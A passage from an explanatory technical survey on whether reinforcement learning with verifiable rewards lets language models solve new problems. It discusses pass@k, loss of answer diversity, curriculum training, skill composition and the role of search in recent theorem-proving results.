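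Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read the successful traces for the hardest questions by hand to check the reasoning. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 questions in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of these had at least one valid trace. The same was true of five of the six AIME 2024 questions they could judge. The curves still crossed after they removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning.

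Guessing therefore explains only part of the starting models' success at large $k$. It explains even less for code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues still found the same crossing there, but it doesn't appear in every case. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported that training raised pass@k for values of $k$ up to 1,024 and gave the model a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench v6.

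### Loss of variety among attempts

As training continues, attempts at the same problem tend to become more alike, so extra attempts add less. A pass@k curve that flattens early is one sign of this, but entropy measures it more directly. If a model that answered the ticket problem with 42 and 30 equally often comes to answer 30 every time, the entropy of its answers falls from 1 bit to zero.

Token entropy, which measures uncertainty about each next token, can be misleading here because a model might word trace B in ten different ways and still answer 30 every time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that some RLVR models became more uncertain about their tokens while their final answers became more concentrated. Across the models they evaluated, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. Yue and colleagues also raised the temperature of a trained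 model until its token entropy matched the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the starting model stayed ahead at large $k$.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace much of the loss to training on problems the model can already solve. If the success rate on a problem is $p$, the benefit of raising it slightly is

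$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to $p$, the probability that a single sample is correct, is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1%, 20 when it is 1%, and practically zero when it is one in eight. Once a problem yields one success in a group of eight, more training on it can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

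In their main experiment, Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls.

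They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, giving each failure a reward of −1. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests. Xiong and colleagues, who measured average accuracy instead, found that dropping such problems was the most helpful change to Reinforce. The two results may be compatible, because penalizing common wrong answers could preserve the model's chance of producing rare alternatives without making a typical attempt much better.

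Suqin Yuan and colleagues use this analysis to weight each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k and to skip problems that could add almost nothing. On OlympiadBench, their method kept pass@256 at the starting model's 78.5%, while ordinary REINFORCE lowered it to 68.7%. But preserving variety led to a lower pass@1 of 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

### Protecting rare solutions

The model is most at risk of losing solutions to problems it rarely solves. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts at a problem, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights, and the rare solution may disappear before training reinforces it. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on problems with starting success rates between about 0.2% and 10%.

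In Zhou's remedy, the starting model attempts each problem eight times. GRPO trains as usual on the problems it solves at least once. On the rest, a KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The table compares this remedy with simpler changes to GRPO, using a single run of each method.

| Change to GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Stop after 300 of 1,000 updates | 25.0% | 70.2% |
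| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Bonus for higher entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| KL penalty only where all eight attempts failed | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. One of Zhou's tables lists 654 rarely solved problems that GRPO lost, but another lists only 201 lost problems of all kinds. The two counts can't both be right if they cover the same test set. The evidence on KL penalties is also mixed. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a much weaker penalty on every problem left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Zhou describes the method as a way to preserve solutions the model already has, and expects new ones to come from elsewhere, such as distillation or search.

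### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long enough run can extend what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Liu and colleagues found new reasoning patterns after longer training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Four of them later worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which found more losses than gains.

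*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how to keep such a run going. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs.

The developers tried to preserve variety in several ways. They sampled at a temperature of 1.2, but found that a high temperature only delayed the fall in entropy. They also raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 40%, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. A small KL penalty worked better, but it increasingly held the model back as the model improved, so the developers made the current model the new reference and restarted the optimizer whenever progress stalled or scores dropped.

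Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle result shows how much a long training run can add where the starting model is weak. But single-attempt accuracy doesn't show whether the starting model could have solved the same puzzles with hundreds of attempts.

### Combining known skills

A model might also learn something new by combining skills it already has. Suppose the answer to the ticket problem becomes an input to a second problem, such as how many euros remain from a budget of 100. A model may be able to solve each problem separately and still fail when it must use the first answer, 42, in the second.

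*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems linked in this way and tested them on chains of three. A 4B model reached 69.4% accuracy, against 40.3% after ordinary RLVR on single problems, and a 30B model reached 78.4%, against 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a task where a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. RL-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expression shapes they hadn't seen before. They took longer to master long, lopsided expressions than ones that split the work evenly.

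Training a model on skills separately often isn't enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on isolated mathematical skills after training but improved much less reliably on problems that combined two of them. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that, for tasks on data structures, models had to train on combined tasks to learn how the skills interact.

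Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can start this process by itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this on chains of algebra problems. When the model was first fine-tuned on some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not improve accuracy, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

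A difference in starting success rates could explain the disagreement. The answer check can reinforce a link between two skills only if the model sometimes makes that link by chance. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. Its models had to apply four string operations in a row, such as rotations and changes of case. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Training first on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61% with half as many training tokens.

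### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the set of solvable problems deliberately. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, in three rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. **Find the edge.** The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, with three random seeds. Five difficulty levels record how many attempts it needed for its first success, from one attempt to more than 256.
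2. **Add a few outside solutions.** A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the current model solves only after more than 32 attempts or not at all. The current model then fine-tunes on these solutions.
3. **Practise.** GRPO trains the model on a chosen range of difficulty levels. The range has to include enough solvable problems, because a batch of impossible ones would produce almost no updates.

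The model then attempts all the problems again, since some that were out of reach may now be solvable.

Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After training with the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these. But the number of unsolved cases fell to 350, not 312, so the trained models must also have failed about 38 problems that their starting models could solve.

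This is good evidence that a training process built around RLVR can solve problems the starting model could not. It doesn't show that the answer check alone can do so, because the teacher supplied new solutions in every round, which ordinary RLVR did not have. The gains also varied, and on Qwen3-8B ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on both AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

One of the five models was a reasoning model distilled from a later version of R1, yet before training it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% of them with 256. A tight limit on response length could produce scores this low, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit.

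A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem would solve it at least once in about half of such tests, so some of the changes from unsolved to solved, and the reverse, are probably luck.

### Other remedies for unsolved problems

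**Hints and partial solutions** start the model closer to the answer. In the earlier example, where each of three steps succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt containing the first two steps raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%. Eight attempts then include at least one success 57% of the time. Once the model has learned the last step, the trainer can remove one of the given steps and repeat. STaR's rationalization goes further by including the final answer in the prompt. The drawback of all these methods is that the model must eventually find the opening steps by itself.

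The partial solution need not come from a stronger model. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), an auxiliary model begins the solution and the model in training completes it. The model in training therefore tries approaches it would rarely choose, and training on successful completions can make those approaches more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a copy of the same model that has already been through reinforcement learning. In one of every 16 attempts, the copy replaces tokens that it considers much less likely than the current model does. The method trains on that attempt only if its answer is correct, and the replacements stop after 60 steps.

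**Further pretraining on relevant material** raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. If a model has read hardly any number theory, training it on textbooks may raise its success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, which reinforcement learning can then improve. Fine-tuning on composed examples did something similar in *Select and Improve* and *Compositional Self-Improvement*. Yue and colleagues caution that although pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough to earn a reward, it also draws the model's attempts towards familiar patterns.

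**Larger sampling budgets** need no new material. They work well when about one attempt in a thousand succeeds, since 3,000 attempts then give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the rate is one in a trillion, no feasible number of attempts is likely to produce a success. *BroRL* (2025) sampled hundreds of attempts per problem, and a 1.5B model that had stalled after 3,000 steps of ProRL training began improving again. The large batches also nearly doubled the number of attempts generated in the same time by using the hardware better. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, but the starting model still scored higher.

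### Theorems, training and search

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal Anthropic model settled a long-standing question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by constructing a counterexample. A formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers. The limits that Yue and colleagues measured in 2025 apply to particular training runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, not to what AI systems can do now.

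Such results can come from training, from search at run time, or from both. If a model finds a proof on 0.1% of attempts, a search that makes 1,024 attempts and checks each with a proof checker will find it 64% of the time, without further training. If training first raises the rate to 1%, the same search almost never fails.

Search can improve a model's results after training. OpenAI reported that choosing among 1,000 attempts raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME from 74% to 93%. According to the public account of the counterexample, an internal model found the argument, but it is unclear how much came from the model's training and how much from search. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, Anthropic would have to test the model from before that training on the same problem with the same amount of search.
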